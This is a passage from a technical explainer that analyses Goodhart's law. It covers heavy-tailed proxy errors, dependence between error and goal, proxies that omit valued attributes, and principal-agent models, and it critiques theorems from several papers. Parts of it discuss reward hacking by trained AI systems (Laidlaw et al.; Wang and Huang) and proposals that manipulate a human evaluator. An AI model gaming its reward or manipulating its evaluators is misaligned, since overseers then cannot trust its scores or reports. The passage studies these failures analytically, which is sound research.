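The theorem doesn't show how quickly the gains disappear. To measure this, Kwa and colleagues also ran the best-of-n simulation described earlier with heavy-tailed errors. The goal followed either a normal distribution or a Student t-distribution with 10 degrees of freedom, which has a power-law tail of 1/x¹⁰. The errors were log-normal or followed t-distributions with 3 or 5 degrees of freedom. In five of the six combinations, the average goal rose at first and began to decline when n reached the hundreds or thousands. In the sixth, with 5 degrees of freedom for the error and 10 for the goal, it kept rising until about the end of the range tested. They also tried errors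 from a Lévy distribution, whose tail is so thick that its variance is infinite, and the average goal never rose clearly above zero.

One of the five declining cases, in which the goal follows the t-distribution and the error is log-normal, does not meet the theorem's conditions. A log-normal tail is eventually thinner than any power law, so sufficiently extreme selection must favour the goal. But that happens only at values of n far larger than Kwa and colleagues could have simulated, and the goal's average value fell over the range they did simulate. The limiting result can therefore be the opposite of the result at any feasible amount of selection.

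Combining several proxies reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that averaging proxies with independent errors makes the typical error smaller but leaves a tail as heavy as the heaviest among them. They suggest using methods from robust statistics instead. In the two-valued example, keeping the top one in a million options by a single proxy yields a good option 51% of the time. Averaging three such proxies raises this to 52%, while taking their median raises it to 62%, because the median is far off only if at least two of the three are. The median still has a power-law tail, about 3/x⁶, so selecting harder on it also eventually returns the chance of a good option to the baseline, but more slowly.

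### Is it unsafe to select fewer than the top 14%?

El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a practical rule from their results. If the correlation between proxy and goal over the whole pool is ρ, they say, it can be counterproductive to keep a smaller share than

α = √(1/ρ² − 1),

which is the same as ε. For a correlation of 0.9, this means keeping about half the options. For 0.99 it means keeping at least 14%, and to select the top 1% safely the correlation would have to be 0.99995. If this held generally, hardly any proxy in practical use would be good enough for strict selection.

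The rule comes from the case of a bounded goal with a power-law error, and the same correlation gives quite different results with other error distributions. The table shows the average value of the goal when the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the overall correlation is 0.99.

| Share kept | Power-law error (β = 4) | Exponential error | Normal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 14% | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
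| Top 4% | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Top 1% | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Top one in 10,000 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Top one in a million | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

Even with the power-law error, 14% is too cautious. The average goal peaks near the top 4%, and the top 1% still does better than the top 14%. The rule drops a constant factor from Theorem 4 that matters a good deal in practice. At the theorem's threshold, the share kept for β = 4 is about ε/6, not ε, which comes to 2.4% here. The average goal peaks somewhat before that threshold. (The printed theorem inverts part of the constant factor, but the lemma behind it gives that part correctly.)

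If goal and error are both normal and the correlation is 0.99, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough bound on selection, e^(−1/(2ε²)), is about 2 × 10⁻¹¹, or one option in 50 billion, and the average goal keeps rising even under stricter selection. The same correlation is therefore compatible both with selection becoming harmful at a few per cent and with it never becoming harmful. This is possible because a correlation mostly reflects ordinary options, which far outnumber the rare ones that determine the outcome of strict selection.

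El-Mhamdi and Hoang list stopping near ε as a question for further work and ask whether the observation is robust.

The power-law column does support a warning that even a good proxy can be of little help when selection is extreme. The proxy here is very accurate over the whole pool, but using it to select the top one in a million gives an average of 0.55, compared with 0.5 for random selection.

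### Log-normal errors

A log-normal variable is one whose logarithm follows a bell curve. Errors of this kind arise when many small independent factors multiply together, and their tail is heavier than an exponential but lighter than a power law. El-Mhamdi and Hoang could not analyse this case theoretically, so they computed it numerically for a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1. With ε = 1/4, the average goal rose, fell, and then rose again above its first peak. With ε = 1/16, it never fell, but its rise slowed and then sped up again. They warn that the computations involve very small numbers and were sometimes noisy, and they leave open whether the second rise can be proved.

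A second rise could not last, because the log-normal distribution is subexponential and the goal is bounded, so Kwa and colleagues' theorem applies and the average must return to 1/2. There is also reason to doubt that the second rise happens at all. How much an extra point of goal helps an option get through depends on how steeply the error's tail falls relative to its height. For a log-normal error, this relative steepness increases to a peak and then keeps decreasing. With ε = 1/4 the peak is at an error of about 2.5, so the average goal can only fall from a threshold of about 3.5 onwards.

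Rounding may explain the numbers. El-Mhamdi and Hoang computed the tail by subtracting two nearly equal quantities, and standard computer arithmetic gives zero when the difference is smaller than about 10⁻¹⁶. This happens first for the options with the lowest goal values, because they need the largest errors. The remaining options have high goal values, so the computed average would go up, much as El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe.

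### How bad is a return to baseline?

If the error is independent of the goal, selecting for a high score cannot push the average goal value below the baseline, however thick the error's tail is. An option with goal value g scores above a threshold m with probability P(ξ > m − g), where ξ is the error, and this probability never decreases as g increases. Selection therefore favours better options or, at worst, treats all options alike. The average can fall below the baseline only if the error depends on the goal, which Kwa and colleagues think is the realistic case.

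*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains the word "catastrophic" by analogy with catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network trained on a second task loses its ability at the first and does about as badly on it as an untrained network. Catastrophic Goodhart likewise erases everything gained since the starting point.

How much a return to baseline matters depends on the base distribution. Suppose a hospital chooses a drug by the highest score on a laboratory test with heavy-tailed errors. If the candidates are five medicines already approved for the condition, a return to baseline means that patients get one of the five at random, which may be acceptable. If the candidates are a million untested chemicals, the same mathematical result means that patients get a random chemical. For text, the baseline is gibberish if the options are random strings, but not if they are answers from a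 well-trained language model.

The baseline is also an average, and people often use only the highest-scoring option. Under very strict selection, that option serves the goal about as well as a random draw from the base distribution. If one in 1,000 of a model's answers would be dangerous to follow, then about one in 1,000 of the top-scoring answers will be dangerous too. People cannot tell this from the scores. In the two-valued example, the options that score above 100 have an average score of about 150, and nearly half of them are bad.

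## When does optimising the proxy make things worse than not optimising?

If a proxy's errors are independent of the goal, selecting for high proxy scores cannot lower the goal's average value below the baseline. A short proof shows that the same holds for other kinds of optimisation.

Let p(g) be the chance that a selection procedure keeps an option whose goal value is g. Suppose the error is independent of the goal and the procedure never favours a lower score over a higher one. Then p(g) never falls as g rises, because a better option draws from the same errors and has a head start. Now take two random options with goal values g₁ and g₂. The better one has at least as high a chance of selection, so the product

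(g₁ − g₂) × (p(g₁) − p(g₂))

is never negative. Its average over all pairs is twice the covariance of G and p(G), so that covariance cannot be negative either. Since

average goal after selection − baseline = Cov(G, p(G)) / (average of p(G)),

selection cannot lower the average goal. The argument doesn't depend on the tails at all. It covers best-of-n sampling as well as thresholds. It also covers the best policy under a KL penalty, if p(g) stands for the factor by which training multiplies the probability of options with goal value g.

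Optimising the proxy is therefore worse than not optimising only when the proxy's error depends on the goal strongly enough to outweigh the advantage that better options have. This happened with the six job applicants, because citations underrated the best of them and overrated a mediocre one.

### Thicker tails for bad options

A small change to the two-valued example is enough to produce harm. Half the options are still good (G = 1) and half bad (G = 0), and a bad option's error still exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for x ≥ 1. But a good option's error now exceeds x with probability 1/x⁴, so huge errors are rarer among good options. For a threshold t of 2 or more, the odds that a selected option is good are

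(1/(t − 1)⁴) / (1/t³) = t³/(t − 1)⁴.

| Threshold | Share kept | Chance of a good option | Chance if both kinds have 1/x³ errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56% | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 5% | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.06% | 0.13 | 0.58 |
| 100 | one in 2 million | 0.01 | 0.51 |

The chance that a selected option is good drops below the baseline of 0.5 at a threshold of about 3.6, where the selector keeps the top 2%. At a threshold of 100, a good option needs an error above 99 to pass, which happens about once in 96 million draws. A bad option needs an error above 100, which happens once in a million. Bad options are therefore about 96 times as likely to pass, despite the good options' head start of one point.

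Over the whole pool, the harmful proxy correlates slightly more strongly with the goal (0.51) than the proxy with equal tails does (0.50).

### A goal that falls without limit

In that example, the errors of bad options are also larger on average (1.5 against 1.33) and more variable, so carefully checking the errors at each quality level might reveal the problem. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove in their Theorem 6 that harm is possible even without these differences. In their construction, the error has mean 0 and variance ε² at every value of the goal, but the average value of the goal tends to minus infinity as selection becomes stricter.

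The goal in this construction is never positive. Its negative, −G, follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, so the baseline is −1 and terrible options exist but are rare. For an option with goal value g, the error takes a fixed negative value half the time. The other half of the time it is positive and follows a power law, exceeding x with a probability proportional to

1/x^(3 + 1/(1 − g)).

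The exponent is 4 for the best options (g = 0), 3.5 for an average one (g = −1) and 3.1 for a very bad one (g = −9), and it approaches 3 as options get worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang then adjust the scale of the power law and the fixed negative value so that the mean and variance come out the same for every g. (The fixed value they print is twice what a mean of zero requires, but this doesn't affect the tails.)

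Two things determine which options pass a high threshold m. Options with goal value −h become rarer as h grows, in proportion to e^(−h). But their chance of passing, roughly m^(−3 − 1/(1 + h)), increases with h. The product of the two is largest when

1 + h = √(ln m),

so the options that pass cluster around a goal value of about 1 − √(ln m). This value keeps getting worse as m rises, and it has no floor.

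The average goal falls extremely slowly, though. With ε = 1, it drops from −1 to −3 only when the threshold reaches about 50,000, which about one option in 10¹⁷ would pass.

Theorem 6 is an existence result. El-Mhamdi and Hoang chose the tails to produce this outcome, and the proof gives no reason to think that real proxies have errors of this form. The theorem also needs a goal that can take arbitrarily bad values. If the goal has a worst possible value, the average can fall towards it but no further. Only the mechanism carries over to other settings: very strict selection moves towards whichever goal values have the thickest error tails. The theorem's assumption about how error and goal depend on each other is explicit but not simple. In the discussion under *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, one of its writers said they had left out infinitely bad outcomes because these require an assumption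 of this kind and they could not think of a simple one.

### When goal and error are jointly normal

Majka and El-Mhamdi, in work they presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, study two particular forms of dependence. In the first, goal and error are jointly normal with mean 0, which means that every weighted sum of the two follows a bell curve. Write a for the variance of the goal, b for the variance of the error and c for their covariance. As the threshold m grows, the average goal among the selected options behaves like

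m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

The numerator is the covariance between goal and proxy, and the denominator is the variance of the proxy. The goal therefore rises with the proxy if a + c is positive and falls if a + c is negative.

Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the goal varies more than the error, so a > b. This guarantees that the numerator, a + c, is positive, because the size of the covariance c is at most √(ab), which is less than a when b < a. The assumption is stronger than necessary, since a + c can be positive even when the error varies more than the goal. If a + c is negative, the expected goal falls without limit as the score rises. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, for example, each extra point of score lowers the expected goal by a quarter of a point. But that proxy has a correlation of −0.35 with the goal over the whole pool, so anyone who checked the correlation would reject it.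 When the variables are jointly normal and the proxy correlates positively with the goal before selection, optimising the proxy never takes the average goal below baseline.

As with independent errors, the correlation between the proxy and the goal among the selected options shrinks towards zero, here in proportion to 1/m. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign because the goal still keeps rising. They add that the correlation can stay close to 1 at any given level of selection if c is close enough to its limit, because the proxy is then almost a fixed multiple of the goal.

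They also conclude that a negative covariance improves the average goal and a positive one worsens it. This comparison assumes equal score thresholds. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, each point of score is worth 0.8 points of goal if c = 0, 0.68 if c = 0.4 and 1.33 if c = −0.4. In the last case the errors tend to lower the scores of good options, so a high-scoring option is on average even better than its score. But the covariance also changes how many options reach a given score. If the selector keeps the top 1% in each case, the average goal is 2.38 for c = 0, 2.61 for c = 0.4 and 2.38 for c = −0.4. The positive covariance is therefore the best of the three when the number of options searched is fixed.

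Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude from this case that dependence does not change the nature of the outcome when goal and error are both light-tailed. Their proof doesn't support so general a conclusion, because in a jointly normal pair the goal can shift the average error but not its spread. Suppose instead that half the options are good and half bad, as before, and that the errors are normal with mean 0, but with a standard deviation of 1 for good options and 2 for bad ones. All the tails are light, yet the chance that a selected option is good falls from 0.63 at a threshold of 0 to exactly 0.5 at 2 (the top 16%), 0.25 at 3 and 0.005 at 5 (the top 0.3%). Even without heavy tails, the highest scores will mostly belong to bad options if the proxy measures them less precisely than good ones.

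### An error that grows as the goal shrinks

In Majka and El-Mhamdi's second case the goal follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, so its minimum is 0. Worse options tend to get larger errors. Given a goal value g, the error exceeds x (for x above a minimum η) with probability

e^(−g × ((x/η)^(β − 1) − 1)).

Over all options, this gives a power law, in which the error exceeds x with probability (η/x)^(β − 1). The probability of a large error depends very strongly on the option's goal value. With β = 4 and η = 1, an option with goal value 0.01 gets an error above 4 more than half the time. For an option with goal value 1, the probability of an error above 4 is about 4 × 10⁻²⁸.

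As the threshold m rises, the average value of the goal among the selected options behaves like (η/m)^(β − 1), so it tends to 0, the worst possible value. It falls faster when β is larger, which means the tail is lighter. Majka and El-Mhamdi therefore report that the harm gets worse as the tail gets lighter, the reverse of the pattern for independent errors.

The formula is right, but the conclusion depends on measuring optimisation by the threshold. The share of options that pass a high threshold, α, is also about (η/m)^(β − 1), so the average goal is approximately α for any β. If the selector keeps one option in a million, the average goal will be about one millionth, provided that selection is strict enough for the formula to apply.

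How strict that is depends heavily on the tail. With β = 4 and η = 1, the average goal value rises from its baseline of 1 to about 3.6 among the top 1 to 2% of options, then drops below baseline when the selector keeps roughly the top 0.1%. With β = 11 and the same η, it drops below baseline only when the selector keeps about one option in 2 × 10¹⁶. Until then, large errors are rare enough that the highest scores still belong mostly to good options. The lighter tail (β = 11) is therefore much safer for any amount of selection that someone could carry out.

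Majka and El-Mhamdi's summary table has no result for a heavy-tailed goal when the goal and the error depend on each other, whether the error is light-tailed or heavy-tailed. This is a large gap, because El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that the effects of algorithms deployed in complex environments often have long tails.

### A recommender that changes its users

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate an example in which nobody chooses the error distribution directly. An algorithm recommends content to a user 100 times, and each piece of content is a number. The user has an intrinsic preference of 0.2, but what they want at any moment is a weighted average of that preference and everything they have already consumed. After each recommendation, the user says whether they want a higher or lower number, and the algorithm adjusts by a step that shrinks over time. Candidate algorithms differ only in the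 size of their steps.

The proxy and the goal are both the user's total satisfaction, calculated under different assumptions about habit. The proxy underestimates how much past content changes what people want. After 100 recommendations, intrinsic preference still has a third of the weight in the proxy's model, but about 5% in the true model.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang drew 100,000 step sizes at random and found a correlation of 0.8 between proxy and goal. The algorithm with the highest goal score reached 56,539. The algorithm with the highest proxy score, 61,099, scored only 986 on the goal. Their step sizes were not far apart, at 0.31 and 0.19 respectively.

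The loss is huge, but it doesn't show that optimising the proxy did worse than not optimising, because El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't give the average goal score of a randomly drawn algorithm to compare with 986. Their measure of satisfaction also exaggerates extremes. A recommendation that exactly matches what the user wants adds 100,000 to the total, while one that misses by 0.1 adds about 100. A few near-perfect matches can therefore decide which algorithm comes first, and the long tail in the discrepancy may come largely from this formula. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say the example isn't compelling evidence about practice and only suggests that feedback loops make dangerous over-optimisation hard to rule out.

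El-Mhamdi and Hoang are more broadly concerned about testing algorithms on fixed data. A recommender changes its users, and so changes the data on which its performance depends, but a score from historical data cannot reflect this. They speculate that test scores might have no long tail while the real effects do. The discrepancy would then be very large when the real effect is disastrous. They suggest that the harm from optimising would depend on whether the goal has a thicker tail of bad outcomes than of good ones.

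That conclusion requires a further assumption, that whatever causes disasters also raises the test score. An algorithm with a goal value of −1,000 and a test score of 5 has a discrepancy of 1,005, but selection depends only on the 5. If disastrous algorithms score no better on the test than others, strict selection doesn't increase their share. A recommender that creates a habit in its users could satisfy the assumption if the test rewards clicks, since people with a habit click more.

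### Why would errors favour bad options?

Examples in which dependence helps are just as easy to construct. If good options have the 1/x³ errors and bad ones the 1/x⁴ errors, the chance that a selected option is good stays above 0.90 at every threshold from 2 upwards and tends to 1 as the threshold rises. So anyone who expects harm needs a reason to think that bad options are more likely to have large errors.

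The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argues in a forum post, *All I know is Goodhart*, that an agent can do best by maximising a proxy it knows to be imperfect. This holds if the agent considers any error in the proxy exactly as likely as its opposite, because the errors then cancel out in expectation. Armstrong's example is a factory whose proxy is the number of straight pieces of metal it produces and whose real goal is nails. A powerful agent that maximised pieces of metal would take over more and more of the world's metal, and the number of nails would collapse. But if the real goal were instead twice the number of pieces of metal, less the number of nails, the proxy would be wrong by the same amount in the opposite direction, and maximising it would serve the goal extremely well. People expect harm because they don't believe anyone would want this second goal.

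Expecting harm is therefore already a belief about the error, and a fairly demanding one. Suppose some default policy serves the goal better than the policy that maximises the proxy. With ξ = M − G, this means that

(ξ under the maximising policy) − (ξ under the default) > (M under the maximising policy) − (M under the default).

For optimisation to make things worse, the error has to grow by more than the proxy does. A more powerful agent can raise the proxy further, so the error must grow more. Armstrong concludes that an agent that expects this would no longer just maximise the proxy, because it would subtract the expected error. A commenter replied that this would achieve little because "you can't get too much work from a single bit of information", and the agent could find a different policy that also scores very highly and fails in some other way.

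Armstrong returned to the symmetry in *The reverse Goodhart problem*. For every proxy that overrates some option, another proxy underrates it by the same amount. One commenter objected that constructing the mirror-image proxy requires knowing the true goal, which people don't. The commenter takes Goodhart's law to mean that a proxy chosen only because it correlated with the goal in the past will almost certainly not correlate with it near the optimum. Even if that is right, a lack of correlation would make further optimisation useless on average rather than harmful.

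The comments on *All I know is Goodhart* contain a better argument for harm. People design a proxy in familiar circumstances, and strong optimisation changes those circumstances until the proxy carries no information about the goal. Optimising it further is then like making random changes, which will mostly make the world worse if it is already unusually good by the standard of the goal. The argument fits a society that already has much of what people want, but not someone choosing from a pool of untested chemicals, where there is nothing valuable yet for random changes to destroy.

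Optimising the proxy can also make things worse because of trade-offs like those in Wentworth's nail factories. In Armstrong's factory, metal used for useless pieces can't be used for nails, so the proxy and the goal move in opposite directions once spare metal runs out. The same happens whenever a proxy omits something people value that uses the same resources.

A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* describes another mechanism. A human expert can ordinarily judge a proposal for making AI safe accurately, but the expert's opinion stops being informative if the proposal contains extremely skilful manipulation. This does harm only if manipulation raises the scores of bad proposals more than those of good ones. That seems likely where effort spent on persuading the expert leaves less for improving the proposal, or where a bad proposal can get a high score only through manipulation.

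Reward hacking usually means that a system scores well on its reward function but badly by its designers' real standard. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines it more precisely, for proxies that correlate positively with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy. Under this definition, reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the base policy achieves. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses the same threshold.

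Laidlaw and colleagues found that training a policy on the proxy alone left the true reward below that of the base policy in four fairly realistic settings: traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose regulation and reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the traffic simulator, for example, a few autonomous cars drive among many human drivers. The true reward depends on total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. Higher speeds go with shorter commutes under ordinary driving, but this correlation broke down when the researchers trained a policy on average speed alone. The correlation between the proxy and the true reward also broke down in the other three settings.

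These results show that harm is more than a mathematical possibility, but four cases that illustrate a definition can't show how common such harm is. The selection models only allow choices among options that the base distribution offers, whereas the trained policies in these cases can reach situations that the base policy rarely or never meets. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition lets the proxy and true reward differ by any amount in those situations, because the correlation is measured on the base policy's behaviour and hardly reflects them.

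## What if the proxy leaves out something people value?

Wentworth's nail factories go wrong because the managers' count leaves out the size and strength of the nails. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modelled this kind of failure mathematically and worked out when optimising a proxy that omits something valuable must eventually do harm.

### Two goods and one budget

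Suppose people value two goods, in amounts s₁ and s₂, with a shared budget of s₁ + s₂ ≤ 10, and s₂ cannot fall below 0.01. The goal is G = ln s₁ + ln s₂. The logarithms give diminishing returns, so each extra unit of a good adds less than the last. The proxy, M = ln s₁, counts only the first good.

The best split is (5, 5), where the goal is 3.22. The proxy is highest at (9.99, 0.01). Moving there from (5, 5) raises the proxy by 0.69 but lowers the goal by 5.5, because the first good almost doubles while the second falls to one five-hundredth of what it was.

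If the goal is s₁ + s₂ instead, the same move does no harm. The total stays at 10 because each unit gained of the first good makes up for the unit lost of the second. The proxy ignores the same good in both cases, so the harm in the first case comes from diminishing returns.

Optimisation can also help before it does harm. If the split starts at (1, 9), where the goal is 2.20, raising s₁ improves the goal until the split reaches (5, 5), the breaking point. The goal then falls, and it drops below its starting value once s₁ passes 9.

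### What the theorems say

In the general model, the state of the world is a list of L attributes, and people want more of each. A state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is continuous and increases with every attribute. In the example, C is s₁ + s₂ − 10. Every attribute also has a floor, the lowest value it can take. The proxy depends on fewer than L attributes and increases with each of them. An AI system moves the world continuously from its starting state, by any route through possible states, until the proxy approaches its highest attainable value or grows without limit.

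Theorem 1 states that if the world settles in some final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were above that value, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy counts. That would raise the proxy, so the state could not have been final.

That may or may not be bad, as the two versions of the example show. Theorem 2 gives the condition for serious harm. For every level u, the set of states that satisfy the constraint and have a goal value of at least u must be compact, which here means closed and bounded. Loosely, anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction must eventually run out of resources or push the goal below u. This test ignores the floors. The two-goods example passes with logarithms, because neither good can exceed 10 or get too close to zero without pushing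 the goal below u. It fails with the simple sum, because 1,000,010 units of the first good and −1,000,000 of the second still add up to 10.

Theorem 2 says that this condition holds if and only if the following is true: for any level u, any proxy of the kind described and any omitted attribute, optimisation eventually takes the goal to u or lower, provided that the floor of that attribute is low enough. (If the proxy only keeps returning towards its maximum instead of settling there, the theorem guarantees only that the goal keeps dropping to such levels.)

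The proviso about the floor matters a great deal. The table shows where the proxy leads in the logarithmic example.

| Floor for s₂ | Goal at the proxy's optimum | Change from (5, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.18 | −0.04 |
| 1 | 2.20 | −1.02 |
| 0.1 | −0.01 | −3.23 |
| 0.01 | −2.30 | −5.52 |
| 0.0001 | −6.91 | −10.13 |

In any one world the harm has a limit, because the goal increases with every attribute and so can never be lower than it would be with every attribute at its floor. When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the harm as arbitrarily large, they mean that for any amount of harm, some floor is low enough to allow it.

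Their Proposition 1 gives conditions that are easier to check. An attribute's sensitivity is the gain in the goal per unit of resources spent on it, or (∂G/∂s_i) / (∂C/∂s_i). The set is compact if each sensitivity never increases as its attribute grows and tends to zero, if G and C are both sums with one term per attribute, and if ∂C/∂s_i stays above a fixed positive number. In the logarithmic example, the sensitivity of each good is 1/s_i, which meets the conditions. In the version with the simple sum, it is always 1, so it does not tend to zero.

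Sensitivity can also fall because each further unit of an attribute uses up more resources than the last. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's illustration, a recommender system affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The goal is the sum of the four, but the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. Optimising a proxy that counts only revenue and engagement quality drives the other two to zero, the lowest value allowed, and ends with a total of 14.1. If the system started with 1 each of revenue and engagement quality and 7 each of diversity and well-being, optimisation lowers the total from 16 to 14.1. Counting more attributes reduces the damage. A proxy for revenue alone leads to a total of 10, and one that omits only well-being leads to 17.3.

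### How much depends on the starting point

The philosopher Sven Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that compactness is too weak a condition in one way and too strong in another. It is too weak because compactness alone doesn't guarantee that optimisation leaves people worse off than before. In his example, people care about happiness x and beauty y, and the goal is x + y. Neither can be negative, and 2^x + 2^y can be at most 20, so the compactness condition holds. Optimising a proxy that counts only happiness gives a total of about 4.25. That is a loss for a world that started at (3, 3), with a total of 6, but a gain for one that started at (2, 2), with a total of 4.

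The compactness condition is too strong because it excludes every goal with a worst possible value. If G can't fall below some number, then every state satisfies G ≥ u for a low enough u, so the set of states that satisfy it is unbounded. Neth shows this with an example that transforms x + y to lie between 0 and 1 without changing which states people prefer. Optimising the proxy still leads to the same corner, but the compactness condition fails.

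This second objection shows that Theorem 2 is a poor guide to ordinary harm, but it doesn't refute the theorem, which is about unlimited harm, something impossible for a goal with a worst value. The goal's value falls below baseline, now defined as its value in the starting state, whenever the starting state is better than the state the proxy leads to. Neth also points out that the theorems describe only the long run. Without further assumptions about the route taken, they can't show how soon the harm begins.

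### Failure without tails

Unlike the theorems about random errors, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model involves no probabilities. In the model, harm occurs because a constraint forces trade-offs and an optimiser takes them further than anyone did before.

Suppose that people have always split the budget equally between the two goods, and that the budget has varied from 4 to 10 over the years. Then G = 2M every year, so the correlation between proxy and goal is 1, and no amount of past data would reveal a problem. An AI system that maximises the proxy then moves the world from (5, 5) to (9.99, 0.01), which is unlike any state in the data. Since M − G = −ln s₂, the discrepancy rises by 6.2 while the proxy rises by only 0.69.

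This is extremal Goodhart in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense, and Theorem 2 comes closest to being a theorem about it. The fit isn't perfect, because the example is also partly causal Goodhart. The equal split was a habit, and the relation between proxy and goal fails because the optimiser doesn't follow that habit. Either way, measuring the first good more precisely wouldn't reduce the loss, but giving the second good even a little weight would. With M = ln s₁ + 0.01 ln s₂, the optimum is at (9.90, 0.10) and the loss falls from 5.5 to 3.2. If the second good gets half the weight of the first, the loss is only 0.12.

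### Teachers, builders and unmeasured work

Economists had long studied the same problem in employment. A principal, such as an employer, relies on an agent whose interests differ, and can reward only what someone can measure. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that AI designers, like people who write contracts, lose part of what they intend when they turn it into something they can implement.

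*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines jobs with several tasks and discusses a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills to concentrate on what the tests cover, and argued that a fixed salary would be better.

Their Proposition 1 gives conditions under which the opponents are right, using the example of a home contractor. The contractor divides attention between qualities that nobody can measure, such as courtesy and care over details, and a measurable one, such as finishing on time. The burden on the contractor depends only on the total attention, and up to a point the contractor is happy to work for fixed pay. The job is worth nothing to the homeowner if the unmeasured qualities get no attention.

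If the homeowner pays even a small bonus for finishing on time, the contractor does best by attending only to speed, which makes the job worthless. If the homeowner penalises finishing on time, the contractor neglects speed entirely. With neither, the contractor has no preference about how to divide the time and is willing to follow the homeowner's wishes. The best bonus is therefore zero, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

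This conclusion is stronger than a recommendation to optimise moderately, since it is best not to optimise the proxy at all. But it depends on the agent doing decent work without a bonus. A randomly initialised neural network does nothing useful before training, so the closest parallel in AI is further training of a system that already behaves well.

The result also depends on how the tasks interact. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026), which places Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's work in the same tradition, distinguishes substitutes, where effort on one task makes further effort on the other harder, from complements, where it makes further effort easier. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the contractor's tasks are perfect substitutes. If teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach higher-order thinking, the optimal reward for test scores is larger in their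 model.

### Agents judged on some of their work

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this theory to trained AI systems. An output has N dimensions of quality, and the evaluation covers only K of them. The agent divides a fixed amount of effort among all N, with diminishing returns in each. It gives an evaluated dimension the weight λr + (1 − λ)w, where r is the evaluator's weight, w is the true weight and λ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour. An unevaluated dimension gets only (1 − λ)w. Their Proposition 1 shows that total quality falls short of the best attainable and that the agent puts less than the ideal effort into each unevaluated dimension. If the solution gives some dimensions no effort, the result for effort is weaker: the agent puts no more than the ideal effort into each unevaluated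 dimension.

Suppose there are two equally important dimensions, quality in each is the square root of the effort spent on it, and the agent has 10 units of effort. The evaluation covers only the first dimension, at its true weight, and λ = 1/2. The agent then maximises √e₁ + ½√e₂ by putting 8 units into the first dimension and 2 into the second. Total quality is 4.24, compared with 4.47 for an even split.

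That is 5% below the ideal, but falling short of the ideal does not mean that training did harm. If the agent had put only 5 units of effort into the task before training, split evenly, total quality would have been 3.16, and training would have improved it. Proposition 1 includes no comparison with an unoptimised system.

Wang and Huang say that the result holds for any method of alignment and any form of evaluation, but the model needs a stricter assumption than finite evaluation, namely that the omitted dimensions have no effect on the score. If an evaluator instead reported the principal's own objective, which is a weighted sum of all N dimensions, the agent would have only one number to maximise but would still divide its effort ideally.

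They also argue that the problem gets worse as agents use more tools. Pairs of tools can interact, so the number of quality dimensions grows with the square of the number of tools, while evaluation budgets usually grow more slowly. If every pair interacts, 10 tools give at least 55 dimensions and 100 tools give at least 5,050. An evaluation that covers five dimensions per tool would then cover at most 91% of the dimensions for 10 tools and 10% for 100 tools.

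The claim about coverage follows from the assumptions, but the claim that distortion keeps growing doesn't. The proof cites Proposition 1 to show that distortion rises as coverage falls, but Proposition 1 doesn't establish this. With equally important dimensions, the same square-root returns and λ = 1/2, the shortfall from the best attainable quality is 5.7% when the evaluation covers a third of the dimensions and 0.5% when it covers 1%. The shortfall shrinks because the agent in the model weights unevaluated dimensions correctly relative to one another, so an evaluation that covers very few dimensions causes almost no distortion. The model therefore doesn't prove that real agents get worse with more tools, though they may well do so.

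### Does the model assume its conclusion?

One could object that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell chose a setting for their theorems in which Goodhart's law was bound to cause problems. Because C increases with every attribute, improving one attribute at the resource limit means giving up some of another. The model therefore assumes trade-offs, and the theorems show what follows from them.

The system can also vary each attribute freely within the constraint, whereas a real recommender chooses which posts to show, and each choice affects revenue, diversity and well-being together. If the things people value tend to rise and fall together in the states a system can easily reach, a proxy that omits some of them may still work well. The same proxy can become harmful, though, when the optimiser is stronger. Suppose in the two-goods example that nobody knows how to push s₂ below half of s₁. The proxy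 then leads to (6.67, 3.33), and the loss is 0.12. If a more capable system finds a way to push s₂ down to a hundredth of s₁, the loss rises to 3.2.

Another objection is that Theorem 2 assumes the proxy never changes, whereas developers revise their proxies when they see bad results. Systems that learn what people want from feedback might also learn this better as their other abilities improve. It would then be an open question whether the proxy improves faster than the system's ability to exploit its remaining flaws.

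Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's only answer to the point about trade-offs is that some resources really are scarce. They largely agree with the objection about revising the proxy. In the second half of their paper, they drop the fixed proxy and examine what corrections would have to be like for people to benefit. Here they also assume that the goal is concave, the constraint function is convex, and both are smooth.

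### Freezing attributes or updating the proxy

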